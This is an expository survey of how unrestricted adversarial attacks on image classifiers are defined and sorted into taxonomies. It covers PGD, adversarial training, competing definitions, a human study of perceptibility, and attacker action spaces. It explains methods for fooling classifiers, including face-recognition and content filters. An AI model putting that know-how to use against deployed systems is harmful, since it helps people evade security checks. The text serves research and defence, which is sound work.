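# Taxonomies of unrestricted adversarial attacks on machine learning models

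## Adversarial examples and the small-perturbation standard

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning model err. The best-known ones are photographs with added noise too faint for a person to notice, which an image-recognition model then labels wrongly. Most research has kept to changes like these, which are small by a fixed mathematical measure. Unrestricted adversarial attacks do not have this limit. The attacker may recolour a picture, bend it or generate a new one, and usually the only condition is that people can still tell what it shows. Because so many attacks are possible, researchers have drawn up taxonomies that sort them into families. These taxonomies take much of their vocabulary from the older research on small changes.

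### A classifier and a three-pixel image

A classifier is a model that assigns an input one of a fixed set of labels. An image input is a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel, or three if the image is in colour. The classifier turns these numbers into a probability for each label and picks the label with the highest. A loss function scores this output against the correct label, and the loss falls as the probability of the correct label rises. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to lower the average loss over many labelled examples. An attacker instead adjusts the input to raise the loss, without changing the parameters.

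An image might have three pixels with brightness x = (0.5, 0.3, 0.1), where 0 is black and 1 is white. A simple classifier computes the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ and labels the image "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The score here is 1.0 − 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the classifier correctly labels the image "cat". Darkening the first and third pixels by 0.1 and brightening the second by 0.1 gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.0), which scores −0.4, so the label changes to "dog". With the usual logistic formula for turning scores into probabilities, the probability of "cat" falls from 55% to 40%, and the loss (the negative logarithm of that probability) rises from 0.60 to 0.91.

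Each pixel moved by only 0.1, but always in its most damaging direction, so the effects added up to 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.6. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* why larger images make this easier. For a linear classifier like the one above, the score can shift by ε × m × n, where ε is the change per pixel value, m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of pixel values. A 32 by 32 colour picture has 3,072 values, so with the same average weight, an attacker can get the same shift of 0.6 by changing each value by about 0.0001.

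Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be fooled by the same method as linear classifiers. When they changed each pixel by 0.25, a linear classifier's error rate at distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%, though the digits remained legible. They also fooled GoogLeNet, a neural network that labels photographs. Its label for a picture changed when they shifted each value by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

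### Measuring the size of a change

A norm measures the size of a change as a single number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. In the example, the change was δ = (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1), so its L-infinity norm is 0.1 and its L2 norm is √0.03, or about 0.17. If the attacker had instead brightened only the middle pixel by 0.17, the L2 norm would be about the same, but the L-infinity norm would rise to 0.17, and a rule that caps it at 0.1 would forbid the change. Both norms belong to a family called the Lp norms.

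The norm-bounded problem is then to find, for an image x with correct label y and a model with parameters θ, the change that raises the loss most within a size limit ε:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The perturbation limit has to be small for the problem to make sense. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture plain grey. A common L-infinity limit for small colour photographs is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps.

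A full threat model states what is assumed about an attacker, including the attacker's goal and knowledge. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model labels a cat image as anything other than "cat", while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one chosen wrong label, such as "dog". A white-box attacker has full access to the model's internals, while a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs.

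### Projected gradient descent

The usual method for the norm-bounded problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker uses the gradient to find whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss, and how fast. Under an L-infinity limit, PGD works as follows.

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
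3. Move each pixel by a small fixed step α, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
4. Project: if a pixel has strayed more than ε from its original value, put it back at the nearest permitted value. Values must also stay within what an image can hold, such as 0 to 255, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives clipping as the way to enforce this.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

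One round is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))), where Π is the projection. The method is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss, which raises the loss itself. Goodfellow and colleagues had used a single step of size ε, called the fast gradient sign method. One such step is already the best possible attack on the three-pixel classifier, because the direction of change that raises the loss is always the same for each pixel. In a neural network that direction changes as the input changes, so the method takes repeated small steps.

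PGD is not guaranteed to find the allowed change that raises a model's loss the most. To see how far it might fall short, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

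### Adversarial training and certified defences

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of training images, the developer runs PGD against the model as it currently stands, swaps the images for their adversarial versions, keeps the correct labels and updates the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. The whole procedure amounts to a minimisation wrapped around the attacker's maximisation:

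minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The success of adversarial training depends heavily on the attack used in the inner loop. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the one-step attack, and their network's error on one-step adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at larger ε, networks trained this way overfitted to the one-step attack and had no resistance to PGD.

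Training with PGD improved results. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a 2017 network trained this way correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of images under a 20-step white-box PGD attack at 8/255. The network was more accurate when the attacker could not use its gradients. Against a 7-step attack, it scored 50.0% when the attacker used its gradients, 64.2% when the attacker computed the changes on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when that copy had received only ordinary training.

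*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models. The most robust one for CIFAR-10 at the same limit classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. The earlier robustness figure comes from a different test, but the improvement is clear. The model still misclassifies about a quarter of images when they can be changed by up to eight brightness steps, and it is less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary model, which reaches 99.5%.

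A certified defence guarantees, for each prediction, that no change of norm at most ε to the input would alter that prediction. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), the guarantee is only probabilistic in some methods, such as randomised smoothing, which pools the model's answers over many noisy copies of the input.

### Why this setting became the standard

By 2018 the norm-bounded problem had become the default. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found well over fifty papers on defences with the same implicit rules, under which the attacker receives a random test image and may make any change to it whose Lp norm stays under ε.

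The rules are exact, so anyone can check whether an attack has obeyed them. If ε is small enough, every image within that distance of an image labelled as a cat still shows a cat, so a computer can mark the model's answers without human judges. Searching for attacks with gradients takes little compute, and the projection step takes one line of code. Once two laboratories agree on a dataset, a norm and an ε, they can rank their defences on one scale. Bunzel's comparison depends on this, because its models come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard with four such settings.

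The small-perturbation standard is defined exactly, but a model's robustness under it is hard to measure exactly. Computing the worst-case change is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Researchers therefore report how a model performs against the attacks they tried, and if those attacks are weak, the results overstate its robustness. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 proposed defences that later work had shown to be less robust than first reported.

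They also recalled that Goodfellow, a co-author of both papers, had intended the problem as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, hoping that its solutions would carry over to other threats. In 2018, they concluded that the solutions did not seem to carry over.

### What a norm misses

Two images that are very close in an Lp norm look alike, but Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) stressed in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that images can also look alike when they are far apart in that norm. Rotating a photograph by three degrees moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by about five pixels. Where a dark edge moves onto a light background, the pixel there changes by most of the brightness range, while a limit of 8/255 allows a change of about 3% of that range. Similarly, if a white dot on a black three-pixel image shifts by one pixel, (0, 1, 0) becomes (0, 0, 1). The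 L-infinity norm of that change is 1, the largest possible, and the L2 norm is about 1.41.

Raising ε enough to allow rotations doesn't solve the problem, because the same limit would also allow the plain grey image. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a set of pictures that are all the same L2 distance from an original, though some look almost identical to it and others are badly degraded.

Engstrom and colleagues rotated each CIFAR-10 test image to 31 angles between −30 and 30 degrees and counted a failure if any angle produced a wrong label. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 24.7% for an ordinary network and from 80.2% to 21.0% for a network with L-infinity adversarial training. Each network classified only about a quarter of the images it had got right when upright correctly at every angle, so the norm-bounded training gave no visible protection against rotation.

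Thirty degrees is a large change, and the networks were small by later standards, but much larger models have a related weakness to much smaller changes. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) shifted images by a single pixel, imitating a slight movement of the camera. The shift significantly changed the internal representations of about 40% of test images in leading models of the time, including OpenCLIP and DINOv2. They also presented a method that cut the success rate of one-pixel attacks to under 5% while lowering accuracy by 1%.

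### Taxonomies, and where they started

Without the norm, no single number separates permitted attacks from forbidden ones, and a rotation and a generated photograph have no common scale of size. Sorting attacks takes a taxonomy, which groups them into classes by a criterion. Unlike a list, a taxonomy already has a place for a newly invented attack, next to others that are alike on that criterion. Crossing two criteria produces a grid, and some of its cells can be empty. Whoever sorts the attacks chooses the criterion, so the same attacks can fall into quite different families.

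The starting point in machine learning security is a scheme that Marco Barreno and four colleagues published in 2006, with spam filters and virus and intrusion detectors in mind. *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008) sets it out as three questions. The first is whether the attacker influences the training data (a causative attack) or only probes and exploits the finished model (an exploratory attack). The second is whether the attack lets harmful inputs through (an integrity violation) or blocks harmless ones (an availability violation). Together, these two questions give four cells, which Barreno illustrates with an intrusion detector.

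| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | The attacker sends harmless traffic that resembles a planned virus, and the retrained detector lets the virus pass | The attacker sends attack traffic that resembles normal use, and the retrained detector blocks normal users |
| Exploratory | The attacker disguises an intrusion until the detector misses it | The attacker makes intrusions seem to come from an innocent machine, which the detector then blocks |

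The third question is whether the attack is aimed at one particular input or whether any of a broad range will do. It splits each cell in two, making eight classes. Barreno calls an attack on one particular input "targeted", whereas the word above refers to a chosen wrong label. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) later added the theft of private information as a third kind of violation and described answers to the third question as lying on a continuous spectrum.

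Barreno claimed that this structure could help people build secure systems, and used it to organise known defences as well as attacks. Sorting the literature this way showed that causative availability attacks had received some attention, but not much. Barreno and colleagues then built two such attacks on SpamBayes, a popular spam filter. One made the filter unusable when the attacker controlled 1% of its training messages. The other kept a particular legitimate email out of the recipient's inbox 90% of the time, if the attacker knew enough about that email. The structure guided the choice of these attacks, but nobody compared the results with those of researchers working from a plain list.

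The scheme is too coarse for adversarial images. If an attacker uses a photograph with PGD noise, a rotated photograph or a fully generated image to evade a content filter that has already been trained, the scheme classifies all three as exploratory integrity attacks. Gilmer and colleagues extended the exploratory branch by also classifying attacks by which inputs the attacker may submit. They distinguished five cases, ranging from undetectable changes to any input at all.

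## What makes an attack unrestricted

Unrestricted attacks have no Lp limit, but researchers differ on which other conditions they must meet. Two groups began using the phrase "unrestricted adversarial examples" at about the same time in 2018, with different meanings, and a third proposed a much narrower definition in 2025.

### Images made from scratch

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, used the term "unrestricted adversarial examples" for images that an attacker synthesises from scratch. In their example, an attacker can put stickers on an existing stop sign, but could also make a new one in a different font or size that people would still recognise and a classifier would not. Their attack searches a generative model for such images.

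Their formal definition is broader than that description. O is the set of images that look realistic to people, o(x) is the label people give to image x, and f(x) is the label the classifier gives it. The unrestricted adversarial examples are then

A = { x ∈ O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }

The formula places no condition on how an image is made. A cat photograph with PGD noise belongs to the set if it still looks like a realistic cat, and Song and colleagues point out that norm-bounded examples are a subset of unrestricted ones. An ordinary photograph that the classifier gets wrong also belongs to the set, even without an attack.

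Without a norm constraint, o(x) is harder to determine, because there may be no original input whose label researchers can copy, so a person has to label the input. Song and colleagues showed each image to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing service, and took the majority vote. Workers could also answer that the image was not legitimate or belonged to no class. On ordinary handwritten digits, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the correct label.

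### Any unambiguous input

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) lets the attacker make the image by any method, and the image need not look natural. It only has to be unambiguous, meaning that every human judge gives it the same label with certainty. The attack succeeds if the model confidently gives a different label. The accompanying announcement, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018), lists new photographs, 3D renderings, edited composites and generated pictures among the possible submissions.

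To show how little of this space the usual research covers, Brown and colleagues estimated what share of all possible images lies within 16 brightness steps of some test image in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With 40,152 test images of 229 by 229 pixels, and at most 32 of 256 values permitted per pixel, the share is at most 40,152 × (32/256)^52,441, or about one in 10^47,354. The paper prints one in 10^4,494, a far larger share than its own formula gives. The figure is less dramatic than it looks, because nearly all the remaining images are meaningless noise that no judge would accept.

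The definition came with a contest that turned it into rules people could apply. Defenders would submit a model that labels a picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers would get its full code and parameters and try to find one clear picture of a bird that the model labelled a bicycle, or the reverse. The model could abstain on an attacker's image without penalty. To stop models from abstaining on everything, the organisers required perfect accuracy on at least 80% of a private set of clean images.

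At least three people would judge every attack image, and one uncertain judge was enough to reject it. Their instructions required the bird or bicycle to fill at least half the image, with no part cut off or hidden. It had to be real, not a toy, drawing or sculpture, although a photorealistic rendering was acceptable. The other class could not appear anywhere, even as a drawing. Brown and Olsson said they discarded doubtful images to make the contest as easy as possible for defenders.

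The organisers would award half the prize money to the first defence that went 90 days without a confident mistake after they put a bounty on it, and the other half to attackers. They planned to publish new attacks every week so that each side could respond to the other.

### How far the contest got

Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. One tried a grid of rotations and shifts, one estimated gradients from the model's outputs to find changes within an L-infinity limit, and one used only the model's final decisions to find small L2 changes. The leaderboard in the contest's code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, gives accuracy when a model may abstain on 20% of the images. An undefended network trained on ImageNet scored 92.2% on the rotated and shifted images, but 1.6% on the L-infinity attack and 4.0% on the L2 attack. In January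 2019 a defence by Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li scored 99.5%, 100% and 95.0%, in the same order. A defence submitted by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato in December 2019 scored 100% on all three.

A perfect score against the three fixed attacks is weak evidence that a defence can withstand unrestricted attacks. Brown and colleagues built a deliberately uninteresting defence that stopped both pixel-noise attacks. It added random noise to each image and returned only a yes or no for each class, which hid the information those attacks needed. They expected other defences to be tailored to the three fixed attacks in similar ways, and this was one reason they gave for holding the two-sided contest.

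That contest appears never to have opened. In April 2020 the organisers were still checking the winning entry and preparing the launch, according to a status note on a copy of the repository's front page kept by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The code last changed on 17 September 2020, according to Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a listing updated in December 2025. The 90-day test therefore has no result, and the perfect scores come only from attacks that defenders knew in advance.

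### The SCOOTER definition

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, took a different approach. SCOOTER is a procedure for testing whether people notice that an attack has altered an image, and its definition of an unrestricted attack makes this part of the requirements. The attacker starts from a real image x, drawn from a source distribution X such as the photographs in ImageNet, and turns it into x′. With o and f again standing for the labels given by people and by the classifier, the conditions can be written like this:

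1. o(x′) = o(x). People give the altered image the same label as the original (semantic preservation).
2. f(x′) ≠ o(x). The classifier does not give it that label (attack success).
3. −Δ ≤ μ_real − μ_modified ≤ Δ. People find the attack's images about as real as untouched ones (imperceptibility within a tolerance).

Here μ_real is the average realism rating that people give to images from X, μ_modified is the average for the attack's images, and Δ is the largest gap that counts as no practical difference. Unlike the first two conditions, the third can't be checked on a single image because it compares averages over many images.

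An unrestricted attack must also set no explicit limit on how much it may change the input. Fazlija and colleagues class the winning method of the 2021 competition "Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet" as restricted because it chose a separate Lp budget for each image.

The definition requires an original x, so it excludes images made without one, such as those from the attack by Song and colleagues, one of the first to be called unrestricted. The newer attack in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack* (2025) is a borderline case. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues write that unrestricted examples must stay faithful to the meaning of the original image, but their method starts from a set of pictures of one concept, such as a particular corgi, and generates new pictures of the corgi in other poses and places. When the set contains several pictures, there is no single x to compare the result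 with, but when it contains only one, the method reduces to an earlier attack, tested by Fazlija and colleagues, that starts from one original.

### Hard cases

The definitions agree about a recoloured photograph that people hardly notice. They come apart on less typical inputs.

| Case | Song and colleagues | Brown and colleagues | Fazlija and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm budget in latent space | Included | Included | Included if people do not notice |
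| Bound on a perceptual distance | Included | Included | Included if people do not notice |
| Visible sticker | Included | Included, but not in the contest if it covers the object | Excluded if pasted in digitally |
| Meaningless "fooling image" | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| True class changes, model's answer does not | Included | Included | Excluded |

Some attacks apply a norm budget in latent space, the compact internal representation from which a generative model produces an image. ACA, one of the attacks tested with SCOOTER, keeps its change to that representation within 0.1, but the resulting images are entirely new and only vaguely resemble the originals. Fazlija and colleagues count ACA as unrestricted but reject the competition winner because of its pixel budget. Whether an attack is unrestricted therefore depends on whether a norm limits the input itself.

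A perceptual distance is a number designed to track how different two images look to people. It is often computed from a neural network's internal features, and some defenders use it during training. An attack bounded by this distance is still unrestricted in the usual sense, because the bound is not an Lp limit on the pixels. The bound does not guarantee that people will miss the change, however. Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 similar automatic measures with people's ratings of individual altered images. The best overall, TOPIQ, had a rank correlation with the ratings of 0.46 for one attack and below 0.3 for the other five, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

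Stickers are hard to classify under every definition. A small sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount, so it breaks an L-infinity limit but can satisfy an L0 limit, which caps the number of changed pixels. Song and colleagues describe stickers as a perturbation-based attack in their introduction, but their formula includes a stickered stop sign as long as it looks realistic and people can still read it. The contest judges would have rejected a sticker that hid part of the bird but accepted a plain one on the wall behind it. Under SCOOTER, a sticker added to a photograph by computer would probably fail, because viewers would notice the editing. If the attacker instead put a real sticker on a real sign and photographed it, viewers might well rate the picture as real, because it is unedited.

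Fooling images are noise or abstract patterns that a classifier confidently assigns to some class. All three definitions exclude them, because they have no true class for the classifier to get wrong. As a result, a model would not have lost the contest for confidently labeling random noise a bicycle, even though that is a serious mistake.

The last case reverses the usual attack by changing the true class while the classifier's answer stays the same. For example, someone might close the loops of a handwritten 3 until everyone reads it as an 8. The formula of Song and colleagues includes the new image because people and the classifier disagree about it. Their definition of norm-bounded examples excludes it because that definition requires the true class to stay the same. In the contest, a bird picture edited into an unmistakable bicycle would have broken any defence that still answered "bird".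 SCOOTER excludes such images because it requires semantic preservation, even though the classifier is just as clearly wrong.

### Do people notice?

Many papers on unrestricted attacks have described their images as imperceptible. Fazlija and colleagues tested this claim for six attacks with 346 participants. Three of the attacks change colours. SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image, while cAdv and Natural Color Fool (NCF) recolour separate regions. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The researchers expected the more sophisticated attacks to be more convincing.

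The attacks started from 2,966 ImageNet photographs. Each had only one labelled object and no watermark or filter, and the target model classified it correctly. The target was ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, adversarially trained against L-infinity changes of up to 4/255, so the attacks had to do more than add faint noise.

Each participant saw the output of only one attack. After tests of colour vision and comprehension, participants rated 50 real and 50 altered images, one at a time, on a five-point scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six more images served as attention checks. Participants never saw an altered image beside its original. The study collected 34,600 ratings, half of them for altered images.

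Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the scores of real and altered images differ by more than the tolerance. Altered images could score more than 0.2 above real ones or more than 0.2 below. An attack counts as imperceptible only if the data rule out both possibilities, each with a p-value under 0.05. An ordinary significance test would not have been suitable, since it may find no difference simply because the study was too small.

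The tolerance of 0.2 comes from the first three experiments. The researchers drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each experiment and measured how much the average rating of real images varied. In the widest case, it ranged from 0.75 to 1.11 around an average of 0.92. The tolerance therefore reflects the noise in people's ratings rather than a judgement about how visible a change must be before it matters.

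| Attack | Participants | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real | Gap | Attempts that fooled the model | Altered images GPT-4o flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 74 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 14.2% | 89.1% |
| cAdv | 61 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 30.8% | 90.2% |
| NCF | 61 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 92.2% | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | 50 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 45.2% | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | 50 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 8.1% | 29.5% |
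| ACA | 50 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 42.8% | 61.4% |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test. The relevant half of the test checks whether altered images score too far below real ones, and its p-value was 1.000 for every attack. Failing an equivalence test does not by itself prove that people see a difference, but gaps this large leave little doubt. Even the smallest, 1.11 points for AdvPP, is more than five times the tolerance, so a somewhat looser threshold would not have changed the outcome.

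Sophistication helped less than expected, since SemAdv, the simplest attack, got a higher average rating for its altered images than four of the other five attacks. The two attacks with the smallest gaps, AdvPP and ACA, also made participants less sure about the real photographs, whose ratings fell to 0.59 and 0.72. Participants took about eight seconds per image in those two experiments, compared with about six in the others.

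The attack that fooled the model most often was the easiest for people to spot, and the one that fooled it least often was the hardest. Six attacks are too few to establish a rule, but a seventh study fits the pattern. It tested a variant of the competition-winning method that creates its images using other models, without access to the target. The variant's gap was 1.01 points, slightly better than AdvPP's, but only 108 of the 2,966 images fooled the target, and the variant also failed the equivalence test.

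The study's set-up probably made the attacks easier to notice than they would be elsewhere. Participants knew they were looking for edited images, and half of the images they rated had been edited. Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge that a robust target model may also require larger changes than an ordinary model would, but they did not repeat the human study with images made against an ordinary model.

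A full study of one attack costs about £215, so the researchers also tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that can read images, as a cheaper first check. They gave it much the same instructions as the participants. Rating all 2,966 images from a fully successful attack would cost about $4.90. GPT-4o rated 95.8% of real photographs as real and flagged around nine in ten altered images from four of the attacks. It flagged only 61.4% of ACA's images and 29.5% of AdvPP's, which people also had the most trouble telling from real photographs. Researchers can use GPT-4o to discard obviously visible attacks early, but fooling GPT-4o does not show that an attack would fool people. Automatic quality measures did worse. A combined ranking on eight of them put NCF first, although people found its images the least convincing.

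### Does imperceptibility belong in the definition?

One reason to require imperceptibility is that a tight Lp limit used to ensure it. Without that limit, an attack can raise its success rate, and so rank higher against other attacks, simply by damaging the image more. NCF would rank first among these six attacks by success rate. Requiring imperceptibility prevents attacks from gaining rank through visible damage, and it provides a test that the many claims of "imperceptible" attacks can fail. People also look at the inputs to some systems, and they might catch an obviously doctored image.

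But the condition excludes most of the attacks that "unrestricted" is supposed to cover. Read strictly, Fazlija and colleagues' definition excludes all six attacks they tested, although they still call them unrestricted. It would also exclude the attack that beat their robust model 92.2% of the time, which a defender could hardly ignore. Song and colleagues argued that any input that fools the classifier without confusing people can be a security threat, and Brown and Olsson noted that real attackers are often not limited to small changes.

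The images that Song and colleagues generated would probably fail a strict test too. They asked people to pick out the adversarial image from a pair that also contained an unrelated real one, so guessing would be right half the time. People picked correctly 76.8% and 78.2% of the time, depending on which defence the images had been made to beat. For images with enough PGD noise to fool the models about as often, the figures were 92.9% and 87.6%. The generated images were harder to spot, but people could still usually pick them out, and they could still read the digits.

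"Imperceptible" also has two meanings. An altered image may be indistinguishable from its original when the two are side by side, or it may merely raise no suspicion on its own. Tonni, Faustini and Dras, in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, separate these meanings for written text, where anyone who has the original can see a changed word. They instead measure how suspicious a text seems to readers. The SCOOTER study is closer to the second meaning than its vocabulary suggests, since its participants never compared an image with its original.

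An attack is better called unrestricted if no Lp norm limits the raw input, with the usual requirement that people can still tell what the input shows. Its visibility is better reported as a separate result, beside its success rate, than made part of the definition. Whether visibility matters depends on the system under attack, specifically on who sees the input before the model acts on it.

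## Grouping attacks by what the attacker may submit

Definitions of an unrestricted attack differ on whether it needs an original image and on what people may notice. Gilmer and colleagues let both vary by attacker and sort attacks by action space, the set of inputs an attacker may submit.

### Five action spaces

The action spaces differ in who chooses the starting point and in what a human observer must see or must fail to notice. Some attackers have to start from an input drawn at random from the data the model normally receives, while others can start from any input.

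| Action space | Starting point | Condition on the submitted input |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given to the attacker | A person cannot detect any change from the original |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given to the attacker | Any change is allowed if the content survives, so a picture of one person must still clearly show that person |
| Non-suspicious input | Chosen by the attacker | A person would take it for a real input |
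| Content-constrained input | Chosen by the attacker | It carries some required content, such as a cat, but any cat will do |
| Unconstrained input | Chosen by the attacker | None |

Suppose the given input is a photograph of a particular cat. An attacker limited to indistinguishable changes can add only very faint noise. An attacker who must preserve the content can also tint the picture green or draw a line across it. If the input only has to avoid suspicion, the attacker can submit an ordinary photograph of an empty sofa. If the input is content-constrained and must contain a cat, the attacker can submit even a garish collage of a different cat. The content-constrained category also includes inputs that no person judges, such as malware that must still run.

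The five spaces cannot all be ranked from strictest to loosest. Every indistinguishable change preserves the content, but an input can look unsuspicious without containing a cat, like the sofa, or contain a cat and still look suspicious, like the collage.

The list also lacks one plausible combination, in which the attacker must start from a given input and the result must look real to someone who hasn't seen the original. The SCOOTER study tested roughly this case, with participants who never saw the originals.

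### Placing real attacks

Gilmer and colleagues argue that anyone who studies a set of rules for attackers for security reasons should give at least one realistic example of it. In their best-known scenario, a pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who have not paid, and a statistical model checks for streams that match the broadcast. The pirate has to start from the broadcast because the viewers want to see that fight. But the viewers also want the pirate to succeed and will put up with odd cropping or a large border, so the attack is a content-preserving perturbation. Real pirates already crop broadcasts or film a television screen. Someone who posts intimate pictures of a particular person to harass them must also start from specific content, although the people who see those pictures are neutral third parties.

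Attacks on voice assistants are harder to classify. The attacker hides a command in a voicemail or television advertisement, and a device in the home responds by unlocking a security system or buying something. The input must be non-suspicious only if someone is in the room to hear it and the device does not confirm the command aloud. Otherwise the attacker has little reason to disguise the sound, and the attack is closer to unconstrained. Earlier researchers had fooled speech systems both with noises that people could not understand and with recordings 99% similar to a clean original. Gilmer and colleagues point out that nobody knew whether a listener would find a nearly unchanged recording or a brief burst of noise more suspicious.

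The category of an attack on face recognition at an entrance also depends on the surroundings. Suppose a group of banned people wants to get any one member past the cameras, while guards who do not know their faces watch for odd behaviour. This attack is non-suspicious, because any disguise will do if it looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. Without the guards, the attack is unconstrained. The attackers start with their own faces, but that matters only if the defender sees those faces before the disguise goes on.

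Spammers are content-constrained because their message must deliver an advertisement but can take any form, including an image built from scratch. Trolls who want to get any objectionable picture onto a social network are also content-constrained. A thief alone with a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition is unconstrained. The thief still has to build something physical to show the camera, but Gilmer and colleagues treat physical limits as a separate matter that can apply in any of the five spaces.

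"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" reports finding no convincing example of an attacker limited to indistinguishable perturbations. Subtle changes often help an attacker, since they may delay detection or make the attack easier to deny. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can usually try a visible one or choose a different starting point.

### Who moves first

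The taxonomy's other axes are the attacker's goal (targeted or untargeted), the attacker's knowledge (from white-box access down to a limited number of queries), and the order of play (who moves first and whether the game repeats).

A defender who moves second has a large advantage. If the attacker's procedure does not depend on the defender's model, running it many times produces inputs from a fixed distribution, which the defender can sample, label and train on. For example, Gilmer and colleagues drew a randomly oriented line across handwritten digits, without using the model's parameters or training data, and needed a median of six queries to find an error. A defender who had seen this attack could add digits with lines through them to the training set.

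The advantage disappears if the attacker uses the model's parameters θ, because the inputs then come from a distribution q_θ that depends on the model. When the defender retrains and gets new parameters θ′, the attacker reruns the procedure and produces inputs from q_θ′, so the defender's samples from q_θ are out of date. Adversarial training addresses this by recomputing the attack as the parameters change.

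In *Machine vs Machine* (2017), Hamm and Mehra used the fast gradient sign method and adversarial training to show how attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. They concluded that researchers should evaluate attacks and defences in pairs, because the success of each depends on the other. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, notes that many papers never state whether the attacker or the defender moves first. In a white-box test, the defender implicitly moves first, because the attacker can inspect only a model that already exists.

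Leaving the order unstated has caused confusion. Several groups proposed detectors that looked for statistical traces of adversarial examples, and Carlini and Wagner then broke many of them with new attacks. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that clearer rules might have avoided this cycle. The detectors had failed as proactive defences, which must anticipate future attacks, but nobody had established whether they were useful as reactive ones, which respond to attacks already in use. Reactive defences can be useful when the game repeats. For example, one earlier spam filter could still make mistakes in the worst case, but it addressed a common attack, the deliberate misspellings that spammers were using at the time.

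### Searching without changing anything

An attacker may not need to alter an input. Brown and colleagues list "simple guess-and-check" as a type of attack, alongside pixel changes and rotations. Gilmer and colleagues call it the test set attack when an attacker submits ordinary inputs and waits for a mistake.

Some defences make it easier to fool a model by submitting random images. Based on the accuracy of the two networks that Engstrom and colleagues tested, an attacker submitting random unrotated images would need about 14 attempts on average to fool the ordinary network, but only about five to fool the adversarially trained one.

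Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how much this matters. He argued that a random test set does not reflect the conditions a deployed model faces, and that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. In his view, a defender should weigh ordinary accuracy against robustness by estimating how often attackers will appear. In one comparison he cited, the defence adversarial logit pairing was better than no defence only if attackers using the assumed method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

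People with no apparent expertise already attack models by guess-and-check. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from Twitter users who had fooled "Not Hotdog", a phone app that detects hot dogs in pictures. Successful inputs included pictures of a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, made the search systematic. They downloaded labelled photographs for 200 ImageNet classes and ran them through two versions of ResNet-50. They discarded a photograph if either network classified any of ten crops correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. To keep the errors varied, they kept at most 15 examples of each confusion, such as a Persian cat labelled a lynx. Finally, they picked clear pictures by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 fooled the networks, 1,452 made the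 shortlist and 80 entered the collection, though they could have picked hundreds more with more time.

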